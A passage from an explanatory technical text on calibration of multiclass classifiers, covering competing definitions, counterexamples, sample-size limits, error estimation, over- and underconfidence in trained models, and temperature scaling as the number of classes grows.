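| (0.2, 0.7, 0.1) | (0.3, 0.7, 0.0) |

Option 1 gets a probability of 0.4 in the first two rows. It is right 50% of the time in the first and 30% in the second, which averages 40%. The other probabilities also match how often their options are right on average, so the model is class-wise calibrated. But the model's confidence is 0.4 only in the first row, where it is right 50% of the time.

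Papers use these names inconsistently. The definition of top-label calibration above comes from *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions* (Gupta and Ramdas, 2022), which warns that other authors use "top-label" for confidence calibration. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) had already used the term that way, and Lane and *h-calibration* (2025) have done so since. Class-wise calibration is also called "marginal calibration", and *Calibration tests in multi-class classification* (2019) calls canonical calibration "strong".

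In clinical research, "strong calibration" is an even stricter standard that requires the probability to be right for each individual patient. *Metrics Reloaded* (Maier-Hein, Reinke and colleagues, 2022), a guide to choosing measures for medical image analysis, calls it a common misconception that a calibrated model meets this standard. Two perfectly calibrated models can give the same patient different probabilities, because each only has to be right on average over the patients to whom it gives the same output.

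### With two options

When K is 2, the two probabilities sum to 1, so either one determines the other. Class-wise and canonical calibration are therefore the same requirement. Top-label calibration is also equivalent, except for ties at exactly 0.5, because the picked option and its confidence determine both probabilities.

Even with two options, confidence calibration is weaker than class-wise or canonical calibration, because it pools "yes at 0.8" with "no at 0.8". Suppose a model gives these two answers equally often, and "yes" is right 90% of the time while "no" is right 70% of the time. The model is right 80% of the time overall, so it passes, although it is underconfident when it answers "yes" and overconfident when it answers "no". Vaicenavicius and colleagues write that confidence, class-wise and canonical calibration are equivalent for two classes, and Maier-Hein and colleagues repeat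 this, but the example shows that confidence calibration is not equivalent to the other two.

When there are two classes, researchers often group cases by the probability of one fixed class, such as "yes", which tests canonical calibration. They usually group by confidence when there are more classes. In the yes/no example, the first method gives an ECE of 0.1 and the second gives 0. An ECE for two options may therefore come from a stricter test than an ECE for ten, and some of the difference between them may be due to the test rather than to K.

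### Right on average, wrong for every class

Gupta and Ramdas built an extreme case to show how little confidence calibration can guarantee. A model diagnoses half the patients with disease 1 and half with disease 2, always with confidence 0.6. The disease 1 diagnoses are right 20% of the time, and the disease 2 diagnoses are always right. Overall, 60% of the diagnoses are right, so the ordinary ECE is zero. But a patient diagnosed with disease 1 wants to know how often that diagnosis is right, and for this patient the model is overconfident by 0.4. For patients diagnosed with disease 2, it is underconfident by 0.4. The top-label ECE, which measures the gap separately for each diagnosis, is 0.4. It can never be smaller than the ordinary ECE, because pooling the diagnoses can't increase the average gap and may let opposite gaps cancel.

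Gupta and Ramdas found a milder version of this in ResNet-50, an image classifier they tested on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Among answers with confidence between 0.5 and 0.6, average confidence was 0.545 and accuracy was almost the same. But within this group, accuracy was about 0.2 when the network picked one class and about 0.9 when it picked another. For the four networks they tested, the top-label ECE was often two to three times the ordinary ECE.

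Some of that increase is probably noise. About 92% of the network's answers had confidence above 0.9, leaving only around 800 of the 10,000 test images for all the lower bins, or roughly ten per class in each bin. With ten images and a true accuracy of 55%, measured accuracy is off by 13 points on average by chance. The evidence is better in the top bin, where the pooled gap was about 0.01 but the gap for one class, which made up about 8% of all answers, was about 0.05.

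Whether adding classes appears to improve or worsen calibration can depend on the definition used. Gupta and Ramdas also tested the same type of network on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes.

| ResNet-50 | 10 classes | 100 classes |
|---|---|---|
| Top-label ECE | 0.025 | 0.118 |
| Class-wise ECE, average per class | 0.0046 | 0.0022 |
| Class-wise ECE, total over all classes | 0.046 | 0.22 |

The top-label error is almost five times as large with 100 classes, while the average class-wise error is half as large. The other three networks showed the same pattern. The average falls because it includes so many probabilities close to zero. If it is multiplied by the number of classes, as in the last row, it rises too. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of K, since the 100-class task is also harder and has fewer test images per class.

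### Turning many options into yes/no problems

Apart from canonical calibration, all of these definitions make claims about one probability at a time. Gupta and Ramdas use this to reduce each of them to ordinary two-outcome problems:

- For confidence calibration, record the confidence of each answer and whether it was right. This makes one problem, whatever K is.
- For top-label calibration, first sort the answers by the option the model picked, then do the same within each group. This makes K problems, and each case belongs to only one of them.
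- For class-wise calibration, take each option k in turn and record pₖ and whether k was the right answer. This also makes K problems, but every case counts in all of them.

Any method for checking or correcting yes/no probabilities can then handle each problem. The same approach works for the model's second or third choice.

The stricter definitions require more data. Gupta and Ramdas had 5,000 CIFAR-100 images for correcting the probabilities, which is 50 per class, or about three per bin with 15 bins. They suspect that this is why their top-label method did badly on that dataset, where the networks rarely picked some classes. They also proved that histogram binning, which replaces every probability in a bin with the frequency observed there, leaves an expected error of at most √(1/(2n)) with n cases per bin. Guaranteeing an expected error of at most 0.05 therefore takes 200 cases per bin.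 With 15 bins, that means 3,000 cases for a single yes/no problem and 300,000 for top-label calibration with 100 classes.

Class-wise calibration uses the data more fully, but the work still grows in proportion to the number of classes. *Consistent and Asymptotically Unbiased Estimation of Proper Calibration Errors* (2023) describes this as a problem when there are very many classes. Correcting each class separately can also leave probabilities that don't sum to 1, and rescaling them to sum to 1 can undo the calibration.

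### Six lists that pass every test but one

A model can satisfy the confidence, top-label and class-wise definitions of calibration and still get every list of probabilities wrong. Vaicenavicius and colleagues built a three-class example of this, which Maier-Hein and colleagues use to show that different calibration measures can disagree. The model in the example produces six lists equally often. Each row below shows one list, with the model's probability for each class next to how often that class occurs when the model gives that list.

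| Class 1: model | Class 1: actual | Class 2: model | Class 2: actual | Class 3: model | Class 3: actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The model's confidence is always 0.6. Across the six rows, the class it picks is right 60%, 70%, 60%, 50%, 70% and 50% of the time, which averages 60%, so the ordinary ECE is zero. The top-label error is also zero, because accuracy averages 60% for each picked class. When the model picks class 1, for example, it is right 70% of the time in one row and 50% in the other.

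Class 1 passes the class-wise test because its average frequency matches each probability it is given. It gets 0.1 in the first two rows, where it occurs 20% and 0% of the time, an average of 10%. It gets 0.3 in the next two, where it occurs 20% and 40% of the time, and 0.6 in the last two, where it occurs 70% and 50% of the time. The frequencies for class 2 also average out to its probabilities, and the probabilities for class 3 are exactly right in every row.

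Yet in each row two of the three probabilities are wrong by 0.1. In the first row, the model rates class 2 as three times as likely as class 1, when the two are equally likely. In the second, it gives class 1 a 10% chance, but class 1 never happens. These errors would often mislead someone comparing the second and third choices, even though any single probability is right on average.

### Why long lists defeat the canonical test

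To test canonical calibration directly, a researcher needs enough cases with the same list of probabilities to compare the list with how often each option was correct. Most models produce probabilities with many decimal places, so the same list may never occur twice. Rounding helps, but the number of possible lists still grows very quickly with the number of options. The table shows how many lists are possible with probabilities in steps of 0.1, and how many cases are needed to check them all if 100 are enough for each list.

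| Options | Possible lists | Cases needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11 | 1,100 |
| 3 | 66 | 6,600 |
| 4 | 286 | 28,600 |
| 10 | 92,378 | 9,237,800 |

Even this understates the difficulty for long lists, because if probabilities come in steps of 0.1, at most ten options can have a probability above zero. A model that spreads its probability over hundreds of options needs much finer steps.

Gupta and Ramdas put the practical limit at about four or five options. Coarser bins don't solve the problem. One simple scheme has a bin for each option, which holds the lists that give that option more than half the probability, and one more bin for all other lists. This last bin covers a quarter of all possible lists when there are three options and 98% when there are ten.

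Real models produce some lists of probabilities more often than others. A classifier that is nearly always confident produces mostly lists with one large number and many tiny ones, which makes these common cases easier to check. Lists that give several options sizable probabilities are rare and remain hard to check, even though the full list matters most in those cases.

One alternative is to check a simpler version of the model's output. Vaicenavicius and colleagues call such a simplification a calibration lens. For example, they merged the ten CIFAR-10 classes into three groups, added up the probabilities in each group, and plotted how far the three totals were from the groups' actual frequencies. Another lens keeps only the few most likely options. A model with perfect canonical calibration is calibrated under every lens, but calibration under one or several lenses doesn't prove that a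 model is canonically calibrated.

Gopalan, Hu and Rothblum (2024), in *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration*, proved that any method, not just binning, needs a number of cases that grows exponentially with K. This holds even for the easier task of telling a perfectly calibrated model from one that is far from calibrated.

The argument compares two cases. In both, the model outputs lists of probabilities drawn at random from an enormous collection of quite different lists. In the first case, the right answer is drawn afresh each time according to the probabilities on the list, so the model is perfectly calibrated. In the second, the answer is drawn this way only the first time a list appears, and the same list has that answer every time afterwards. The model is then badly miscalibrated, because it spreads probability over several options even though the list completely determines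 the answer.

Until some list appears twice, the two worlds produce exactly the same kind of data, so no test can distinguish them. Waiting for a repeat is a version of the birthday problem, in which 23 people are enough for an even chance that two share a birthday. The number of cases needed grows with the square root of the number of lists. With 92,378 equally common lists, an even chance of a repeat takes about 360 cases, far fewer than the nine million in the table. But the number of lists in the proof grows exponentially with K, so the number of cases needed also grows exponentially.

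Tolerating small errors doesn't remove the barrier. Gopalan and colleagues proved the same kind of result for a smoothed version of canonical calibration, which treats similar lists similarly instead of requiring an exact match.

### Calibration for groups of options

Many decisions depend on a group of options, such as whether a photograph shows any kind of animal. To get that probability, one adds up the probabilities of all the animals in the list. Gopalan and colleagues point out that class-wise calibration doesn't make the total reliable. With three options it does, because any two of them are simply the alternative to the third. With four it can fail, as these three equally common lists show:

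| Cat, dog, car, house | Actual frequencies | Cat or dog: model | Cat or dog: actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.4) | (0.3, 0.3, 0.0, 0.4) | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| (0.2, 0.4, 0.2, 0.2) | (0.1, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2) | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| (0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2) | (0.4, 0.1, 0.3, 0.2) | 0.6 | 0.5 |

This model is confidence, top-label and class-wise calibrated. But when its probabilities for cat and dog add up to 40%, the photograph shows one of them 60% of the time.

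Gopalan and colleagues propose an intermediate requirement, projected smooth calibration, which covers questions about groups of answer options without requiring the full canonical test.

1. Choose any group of options and add up their probabilities. The total should be calibrated as the answer to a yes/no question, and this should hold for every possible group.
2. To test one group, choose a threshold, such as 0.7. Among all cases where the total is at least 0.7, compare the average total with how often the right answer was in the group.
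3. Looking for the worst group and threshold turns out to be too hard. Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no algorithm can do it in a time that grows only polynomially with K. An earlier proposal, decision calibration, needs a manageable number of cases but runs into this computing problem.
4. Replace the sharp threshold with a gradual weight. A total of 0.699 then counts almost as much as 0.701, instead of not counting at all. This small change makes the search feasible.

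In the formal definition, yₖ is 1 if option k is right and 0 otherwise, and the error is the largest possible size of

average of [w₁(p) × (y₁ − p₁) + … + w_K(p) × (y_K − p_K)]

Each weight wₖ depends only on a weighted sum of the probabilities in the list p. The weight stays between −1 and 1 and can't change faster than that sum does. Setting the sum's coefficients to 1 for the animals and 0 for everything else gives the question about animals.

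If this error is small, every group has a perfectly calibrated yes/no forecaster whose probabilities are close to the model's totals. However, the forecasters for different groups, such as "animal" and "pet", might not all come from a single calibrated list of probabilities.

The number of cases and the computing time grow as K to a power proportional to 1/α, where α is the error the test should detect. For a fixed α this is polynomial in K, a big theoretical improvement on exponential growth, but the power can be large. If the constant of proportionality were 1, an α of 0.1 would give a bound of K¹⁰, or ten billion cases for ten options, compared with nine million in the simple count above. Fewer cases are needed if only small groups matter, because the bound then depends on group size instead of K. Gopalan and colleagues also showed that, under standard assumptions, no algorithm can be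 polynomial in both K and 1/α, so some of this growth is unavoidable.

### Estimating the error without bins

Researchers usually want to estimate how large the calibration error is. *V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) introduced a method that works on the full list of probabilities and doesn't need bins. It estimates how much the best possible correction would improve the probabilities.

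The method divides the test data into five parts. It trains a correction on four parts, applies it to the fifth, and repeats this until every part has been corrected. The correction starts with temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by one number, and then adds adjustments from many small decision trees. The trees can catch errors that simpler corrections miss. On the six lists above, temperature scaling alone would not reveal any errors, because errors in opposite directions cancel at each rank.

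V-ECE estimates the total absolute error using only the direction of each correction. Suppose an option gets 0.8 and is right 70% of the time. If the correction lowers 0.8 by any amount, each case adds 0.8 minus the outcome (1 or 0), and the average is 0.1, which is the true gap. If the correction raises 0.8 instead, the average is −0.1. Mistakes in the correction can therefore only reduce the estimate, so on average it is never above the true error. Binned ECE tends to overestimate the error, because random variation within bins looks like miscalibration.

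Squared errors are harder to estimate because the size of the correction matters too. Suppose the true value is 0.7 and the correction changes 0.8 to 0.5. The estimate of the absolute gap is still 0.1. The true squared error is 0.01, but its estimate is 0.01 − 0.04 = −0.03, which V-ECE reports as zero.

Berta and colleagues tested V-ECE on 168 classifiers from 21 datasets with 3 to 26 classes. They fitted a separate model to the real outcomes and drew new outcomes from its probabilities, so that they would know the true error. V-ECE typically recovered about 70% of the total absolute error, but only about a third of the squared error. It overestimated the error in at most 10% of tests. They compared it with an existing multiclass method that averages over similar lists, which typically gave more than twice the true absolute error. V-ECE was also the best at ranking models from the same dataset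 by their calibration error.

With two classes, V-ECE recovered about 84% of the absolute error. Error sizes for different numbers of classes are not directly comparable, because the two-class figure counts the gap for one class, while the multiclass figure sums the gaps for all classes. With two classes, the gap is the same size for both, so summing them would double the figure.

For two options, the method also splits the error into overconfidence and underconfidence. In the earlier ECE example with ten answers, the error of 0.25 would split into 0.15 of overconfidence from the high-confidence answers and 0.10 of underconfidence from the others. In simulations where the model was overconfident on some predictions and underconfident on others, V-ECE recovered both parts.

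With more than two options, the split between overconfidence and underconfidence applies only to the top option against all the others together. It doesn't show whether the second or third option gets too much probability. The two-option formula also needs a small change so that it measures overconfidence and underconfidence relative to the option the model picked. Without this change, it treats whichever side has more than 50% as the favourite. If the top option has a probability of 0.3, the favourite would be "any other option", and the formula would label overconfidence as underconfidence and vice versa.

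V-ECE is defined for any K, but Berta and colleagues tested it on at most 26 classes, so its accuracy with hundreds or thousands is unknown. A low estimate also doesn't prove that a model is calibrated. In the second of Gopalan and colleagues' two worlds, where each list always has the same answer, a correction trained on some lists wouldn't help with new ones, so V-ECE would be near zero even though the true error was large.

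Berta and colleagues show that no formula can remove all bias from an estimate of the absolute error, even for a model that always gives 0.5 to a yes/no question. The average result of any estimator based on a fixed number of outcomes is a polynomial in the true frequency. A polynomial is a smooth curve, but the absolute error has a sharp corner at 0.5, so the two cannot be equal at every frequency.

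An upper limit on the canonical error is easier to obtain but often very loose. Maier-Hein and colleagues recommend the square root of the Brier score, which is never below the canonical error when both use squared differences. For the six lists, this limit is 0.73 and the actual error is 0.14. Most of the limit comes from uncertainty in the outcomes, which would remain even if every probability were right.

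## Overconfidence and underconfidence in trained classifiers

A softmax classifier can be overconfident or underconfident with any number of options, depending on what training does to the logits. Researchers understand this best for two classes, especially for logistic regression, one of the simplest trained classifiers. Logistic regression multiplies each of an input's d features by a weight and sums the results to get a logit z. The logistic function, 1 ÷ (1 + e^−z), then turns z into a probability. This is the softmax for K = 2, where z is the difference between the two classes' logits. Training chooses the weights that make the labels of n training examples as probable as possible.

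### Why logistic regression is overconfident

When there are more features than examples, some set of weights can usually classify every training example correctly. Multiplying those weights by ten makes the training labels more probable, so the weights grow without limit and every probability approaches 0 or 1. Overconfidence is then unsurprising, and many researchers had blamed the overconfidence of neural networks on their large number of parameters.

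Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence*, studied a case that should be much easier. There are far more examples than features, and a logistic model generated the labels, so the right weights would give perfectly calibrated probabilities. They proved that the fitted model is still overconfident at every confidence level between 0.5 and 1. When n and d are both large and d/n is small, the gap at confidence p is

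confidence − accuracy ≈ C × d/n

where C is a positive number that depends on p and on how strongly the features predict the label. Doubling the number of examples roughly halves the gap.

Small random errors in the weights cause the gap in two ways. First, they make the fitted logits too large. A high logit is partly due to these errors, so the true logit is closer to zero on average. If the fitted logits are 20% too large, a case with a confidence of 0.8 has a true probability of 0.76.

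The second cause is that cases with the same fitted logit have different true logits. Suppose that among cases with a confidence of 0.8, the true logit is 1 higher than the fitted one in half and 1 lower in the other half. The fitted logits are right on average, but the true probabilities are 0.92 and 0.60, which average 0.76. The logistic function flattens as it approaches 1, so raising the logit by 1 adds less probability than lowering it by 1 takes away.

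Traditional statistical theory holds the number of features, d, fixed while the number of examples, n, grows, and predicts that overconfidence and underconfidence are about equally likely. The consistent overconfidence appears when d is a fixed fraction of n, which Bai and colleagues argue is closer to practice. In their simulations with 100 features and between 400 and 10,000 examples, the model was overconfident every time, by almost exactly the predicted amount.

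The second cause depends on the shape of the activation function, which turns the logit into a probability. Bai and colleagues proved that the model is overconfident wherever this function bends downwards above 0.5, as the logistic function always does. If the function bends upwards instead, variation in the true logits raises the average probability and can outweigh the first cause. They built an activation that does this near zero:

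probability = ½ + (z − sin z) ÷ 4π, for z between −2π and 2π

With this activation, the model was underconfident only for confidences between 0.50 and 0.51. No activation can make such a model underconfident at every confidence level, because a function that can't exceed 1 has to flatten out somewhere.

These proofs assume no penalty on large weights, but most practitioners add one, which is called regularisation. *Theoretical characterization of uncertainty in high-dimensional linear classification* (Clarté, Loureiro and colleagues, 2022) shows that the right penalty reduces overconfidence in a similar two-class model. Too strong a penalty would cause underconfidence: if it shrinks all the weights almost to zero, every probability is close to 0.5 even when the model is usually right. The paper also shows that probabilities are calibrated if they are averaged over all possible sets of weights,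 with sets that fit the data better counting for more, so overconfidence comes from treating one estimated set of weights as certain.

Bai and colleagues also tested a softmax version with five classes, using 25,000 training images from CIFAR-10 with 3,072 features each. It was overconfident on the real labels. They then drew new labels at random from the fitted model's probabilities, so that a model of the same form could be exactly right, and trained it again on those labels. The new model was even more overconfident. Overconfidence can therefore occur with more than two classes and even when the model has the right form. The experiment had no two-class version on the same images, so it can't show whether overconfidence is worse with five classes than with two.

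### Ten, a hundred and a thousand classes

Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana found in 2005 that neural networks were usually well calibrated on two-class tasks. Guo and colleagues reported in 2017 that this was no longer true of modern networks, and they tested most of these on tasks with many more classes. The table gives some of their results before any correction. ImageNet is a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and LeNet is a small network designed in 1998.

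| Network and dataset | Classes | Training images per class | Error rate | ECE | ECE ÷ error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet 5, CIFAR-10 | 10 | 4,500 | 15.6% | 3.0% | 0.19 |
| LeNet 5, CIFAR-100 | 100 | 450 | 44.9% | 4.9% | 0.11 |
| ResNet 110, CIFAR-10 | 10 | 4,500 | 6.2% | 4.6% | 0.74 |
| ResNet 110, CIFAR-100 | 100 | 450 | 27.8% | 16.5% | 0.59 |
| ResNet 152, ImageNet | 1,000 | about 1,300 | 22.3% | 5.5% | 0.25 |

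The expected calibration error (ECE) of ResNet 110 was more than three times as high with 100 classes as with 10. But ResNet 152, a deeper network of the same type, had an ECE of only 5.5% with 1,000 classes, so calibration did not always get worse as the number of classes grew.

Comparing CIFAR-10 with CIFAR-100 doesn't isolate the effect of K either, because CIFAR-100 is also a harder task and has only a tenth as many training images per class.

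A higher error rate also leaves more room for overconfidence. Confidence can't exceed 100%, so a network that is wrong 6.2% of the time can be overconfident by at most 6.2 points on average. If all the ECE in the table is overconfidence, ResNet 110 reached 74% of its maximum on CIFAR-10 and 59% on CIFAR-100, so by this measure it did worse with ten classes.

In other results from Guo and colleagues, ECE varied widely even when K hardly changed. A ResNet trained to read the ten digits in photographs of house numbers had an ECE of 0.4%, about a tenth of ResNet 110's on CIFAR-10. Another ResNet had an ECE of 9.2% on 200 species of bird and 4.3% on 196 types of car.

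They also tested one type of language network on film reviews labelled with two or five levels of sentiment. The error rate was 12% with two labels and 50% with five, but the ECE was almost the same, at 6.6% and 6.7%. This comparison comes closer to changing only K, because the kind of text and network stayed the same. But the two versions didn't use exactly the same reviews, and with about 2,000 test sentences in each, chance could easily hide a difference of a percentage point.

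### What training does to the logits

Guo and colleagues proposed that larger networks and weaker regularisation had made calibration worse. Making a ResNet deeper or wider on CIFAR-100 could lower its error rate, but substantially raised its ECE. Batch normalisation, which keeps the values inside a network in a steady range during training, made a six-layer network slightly more accurate but less well calibrated. Increasing the penalty on large weights improved calibration, even well beyond the level that gave the best accuracy. Guo and colleagues did not claim that these experiments proved the cause.

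Their explanation is similar to the one for logistic regression with too many features. Training reduces a loss, which for each example is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gives to the right class. With two classes, a lead of 3 logits for the right class gives a loss of 0.049, and a lead of 6 gives 0.002. A network that already classifies nearly every training example correctly can therefore keep reducing its loss just by becoming more confident. That extra confidence may not be justified on new images. When Guo and colleagues trained a ResNet on CIFAR-100, its test error fell from 29% to 27% late in training while its loss on the test images rose.

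The arithmetic of adding options to fixed logits only partly applies to trained networks, because a network trained on 1,000 classes learns logits suited to 1,000 classes. If all the wrong classes have equal logits, the correct class's logit must be about 9.9 higher than theirs to get the loss down to 0.049, compared with 3 higher when there are only two classes. Training pushes the network towards that larger lead. A wide ResNet that Guo and colleagues trained on CIFAR-100 had an average confidence of 87% and an accuracy of 72%, so its confidence was high even with 99 wrong classes to share the probability.

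### Newer image models are often underconfident

Training methods have changed since 2017, and some newer classifiers are underconfident rather than overconfident. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared three image models published in 2022 and 2023 (ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA) with three older ones (ResNet, Vision Transformer and Swin Transformer). On ordinary ImageNet photographs, the newer models were more accurate but underconfident. ConvNeXt had an accuracy of 86.2% and an ECE of 0.094, compared with 81.8% and 0.038 for the Vision Transformer. If ConvNeXt was underconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence was about 77%.

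All six models were tested on the same images with the same 1,000 classes, so K can't explain why some were overconfident and others underconfident. Hekler and colleagues did not isolate the cause, but they suggest it may be the networks' design, training on larger image collections, stronger regularisation, or some combination of these.

Label smoothing, a common form of regularisation, can make a network underconfident. It might lower the training target for the right class from 1 to 0.9 plus a share of the remaining 0.1, which is split equally among all K classes. The right class then has a target of 0.95 with two classes and just over 0.90 with 1,000. A network whose confidence on new images matches this target will be underconfident if its accuracy is higher.

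Hekler and colleagues also tested the models under distribution shift, where the test images differ from those used in training. They used 95 altered versions of ImageNet, made with 19 kinds of damage, such as blur, fog and pixelation, at five levels of severity. As the damage increased, both the older and newer models became less accurate, but ECE rose for the older models and fell for the newer ones.

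The newer models' ECE improved because the distribution shift partly offset their initial underconfidence. Shift usually lowers accuracy more than confidence, which brings an underconfident model closer to calibration but makes an overconfident one more overconfident. The same thing happened on ImageNet-V2, a set of new photographs collected in the same way as the originals. The newer models' ECE fell by 0.022 to 0.037, and the older models' rose by 0.016 to 0.051. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because an older ResNet misclassified them, the newer models' ECE stayed about the same, while the older models' calibration got much worse.

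Correcting the underconfidence removes this protection. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, temperature scaling reduced ConvNeXt's ECE from 0.094 to 0.016. But the correction makes an underconfident model more confident on every image, including unfamiliar ones on which it is less accurate. For EVA, it raised the ECE by 0.018 at the fourth level of damage and by 0.034 at the fifth. It also worsened EVA's calibration on ImageNet-V2, where the images had changed fairly little. It improved ConvNeXt's calibration on ImageNet-V2 but worsened it on ImageNet-A.

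The pattern on ImageNet did not carry over to medical images. Hekler and colleagues adapted four of the models to breast ultrasound and chest X-rays (two classes each), retinal scans (four) and skin lesions (seven). On all four tasks, the two convolutional networks, the older ResNet and the newer ConvNeXt, were better calibrated than the two transformers. When the researchers damaged the skin images, higher error rates again went with higher ECE, even for the newer models. They concluded that the resilience on ImageNet probably came from training on vast numbers of similar photographs. The medical tasks have few classes, but they also have less data, unequal class sizes and very different images, so the effect of K can't be isolated from these results.

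### Unequal classes

Class imbalance, in which one class is much rarer than another, can also affect calibration. Lyu, Zhou and Zhong (2025) analysed imbalance between two classes in *A statistical theory of overfitting for imbalanced classification*. They mainly studied the support vector machine, a classifier that separates the classes with a boundary placed as far as possible from the nearest training examples.

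With enough features, a boundary can separate the training examples perfectly, even when the classes really overlap. Training moves the scores of examples that would have fallen inside the margin out to its edge. It doesn't move the scores of new examples, so some of them fall on the wrong side of the boundary. The error rate is higher for the rare class because it has few training examples to move, and the boundary ends up closer to its typical scores. In a simulation with 10,000 examples, 4,000 features and a rare class of 15%, training moved more than half of the rare class's scores to the edge of the margin. As the rare class's share of the examples approaches zero, its error rate on new examples approaches 100%.

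A common remedy is to shift the boundary until the two classes have equal error rates. Lyu and colleagues found in simulations that, after this shift, calibration error still grew as the classes became more unequal. They also proved that the Brier score gets worse, even though its uncertainty part falls as one class becomes rarer, from 0.25 for equal classes to 0.09 when the rare class makes up 10%. The rest of the score must therefore worsen by more than the uncertainty part falls, through poorer calibration, poorer separation of likely from unlikely cases, or both.

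The shift itself causes part of the miscalibration, because the model then assigns probabilities as if the classes were equally common. It gives a case exactly on the boundary a probability of 0.5 for each class. In the theory's setting, such a case belongs to the rare class only as often as that class occurs overall, so 10% of the time if the class makes up 10% of the data. The result therefore applies to imbalance combined with this remedy, and doesn't show that imbalance has the same effect on a model without it.

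Imbalance matters for larger K because class-wise calibration treats each of the K classes as a separate yes/no problem. If the classes are equally common, "yes" is the right answer 10% of the time with ten classes and 0.1% of the time with 1,000. As *Confidence Calibration of Classifiers with Many Classes* (2024) points out, a set of 25,000 labelled ImageNet images has only 25 positive examples for each class.

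With 15 bins, there are fewer than two positive examples per bin. This shortage is a different problem from the one in the theory, which concerns classifiers with very many features. A correction for one class usually has a single input, the probability the classifier gave that class. The theory applies more directly when someone trains K separate classifiers, each on the full set of features. To avoid correcting each class separately, *Confidence Calibration of Classifiers with Many Classes* proposes correcting only the confidence in the top choice.

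Lyu and colleagues give proofs only for two classes. They also found the same distortion of training scores with three classes, in both simulated data and CIFAR-10 images, and conjecture that it occurs for any number of classes.

### Changing only the number of classes

Few experiments have varied only the number of classes and measured the effect on a trained classifier's calibration. One obstacle is that adding classes also changes the total number of training examples, the number per class, or both. A good experiment would need at least two versions, one that holds the total fixed and one that holds the number per class fixed.

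*Is it enough to optimize CNN architectures on ImageNet?* (2021) cut ImageNet down to 100, 10, 5 and 2 randomly chosen classes and trained 500 network designs on each version, but it measured error rates instead of calibration. It also included a control to separate the effect of fewer classes from that of less data. The number of classes strongly affected which designs did best. Error rates on CIFAR-10 had a correlation of −0.10 with those on the full ImageNet, but 0.45 with those on a version of ImageNet with a similar number of classes. Since the best design changes with the number of classes, a comparison that uses one network throughout may give a different answer from one that picks the best network for each number of classes.

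Simulations can better isolate the effect of K because the researcher sets the probabilities directly. In *Calibration tests in multi-class classification*, the estimated ECE of the full list of probabilities became more inflated as K grew, even for perfectly calibrated models. Some apparent effects of K could therefore come from the measure. But these simulations involve no training, so they can't show how having more classes affects what a classifier learns.

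Another approach is to change the list of labels without retraining the model. This is possible with vision-language models such as CLIP, which match a picture to written descriptions and can use labels they weren't trained to choose between. In *An Empirical Study Into What Matters for Calibrating Vision–Language Models*, Tu, Deng and colleagues (2024) tested 35 of these models with broad labels such as "spider" and narrow ones such as "black widow". They fitted a temperature with one kind of label and applied it to the other. This reduced ECE considerably, though not quite as much as fitting and testing with the same kind of label.

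How much correction these models need therefore seems to depend only modestly on how finely the labels divide the images. But Tu and colleagues fitted the temperature on photographs and tested it on sketches, so the images changed along with the labels. A cleaner test would keep each image the same and add wrong labels one at a time, much as Khan and colleagues did with lists of options for text.

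## Temperature scaling and other corrections as classes multiply

Anyone with enough labelled examples can correct a trained classifier's probabilities without retraining it. The best-known correction is temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues proposed for neural networks in 2017. It divides every logit by the same positive number, the temperature T, before the softmax:

probability of option k = e^(zₖ/T) ÷ (e^(z₁/T) + … + e^(z_K/T))

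At T = 1 nothing changes. A T above 1 shrinks the gaps between the logits and lowers confidence, and as T grows every probability approaches 1/K. A T below 1 widens the gaps and raises confidence, which helps when a model is underconfident. Dividing all the logits by the same positive number leaves the largest one largest, so the chosen answer and the accuracy stay the same.

To find T, the analyst sets aside labelled examples not used in training and picks the T that minimizes the average log loss on them (minus the logarithm of the right option's probability). Suppose a model answers 100 yes/no questions, always with a lead of 3 logits, and gets 82 right. Its confidence is 0.95 and its log loss is 0.59. At T = 2, which is very close to the best value, the lead shrinks to 1.5, confidence falls to 0.82 and the log loss drops to 0.47. At T = 4, confidence falls to 0.68, which is too low, and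 the log loss rises to 0.52.

With more than two options, temperature scaling can change how answers rank by confidence, even though the answers stay the same. Suppose two questions have ten options each. On the first, the top option leads one rival by 2 logits and the other eight are too far behind to matter, so confidence is 0.88. On the second, the top option leads nine equal rivals by 4.4 logits, so confidence is 0.90. At T = 2, confidence falls to 0.73 on the first question and 0.50 on the second, which reverses their order. This can't happen with two options, where confidence depends only on the lead.

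### Reusing a temperature when the number of options changes

The same temperature has a different effect on short and long lists. Here the top option leads each of K − 1 equal rivals by 3 logits:

| | K = 2 | K = 4 | K = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence at T = 1 | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.69 |
| Confidence at T = 2 | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.33 |

If all the rival options have equal logits, temperature scaling divides the top option's lead, m, by T but leaves the term for the number of rivals unchanged, so the log-odds of confidence become m/T − ln(K − 1), where K is the number of options. The effect of K is even larger when the starting confidence is the same. A confidence of 0.95 requires a lead of 2.9 logits with two options, 5.1 with ten and 9.9 with 1,000. A temperature of 2 halves those leads, which lowers confidence to 0.81 with two options, 0.59 with ten and 0.12 with 1,000.

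Whether 0.12 is right depends on the errors in the logits. Suppose the model always exaggerates the difference between two options' logits by a factor of two. Then T = 2 gives the right probabilities for any number of options, so a temperature fitted on two-option questions works as well on ten-option ones. This requires that adding options doesn't change the logits of the existing ones, and that the model exaggerates the new options' logits by the same factor.

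When a language model reads all the options in one prompt, adding options often changes the logits of the existing ones. The software for the small model Laya doubles the differences between logits on lists of more than ten options, so a temperature fitted on shorter lists would have to be doubled for those lists.

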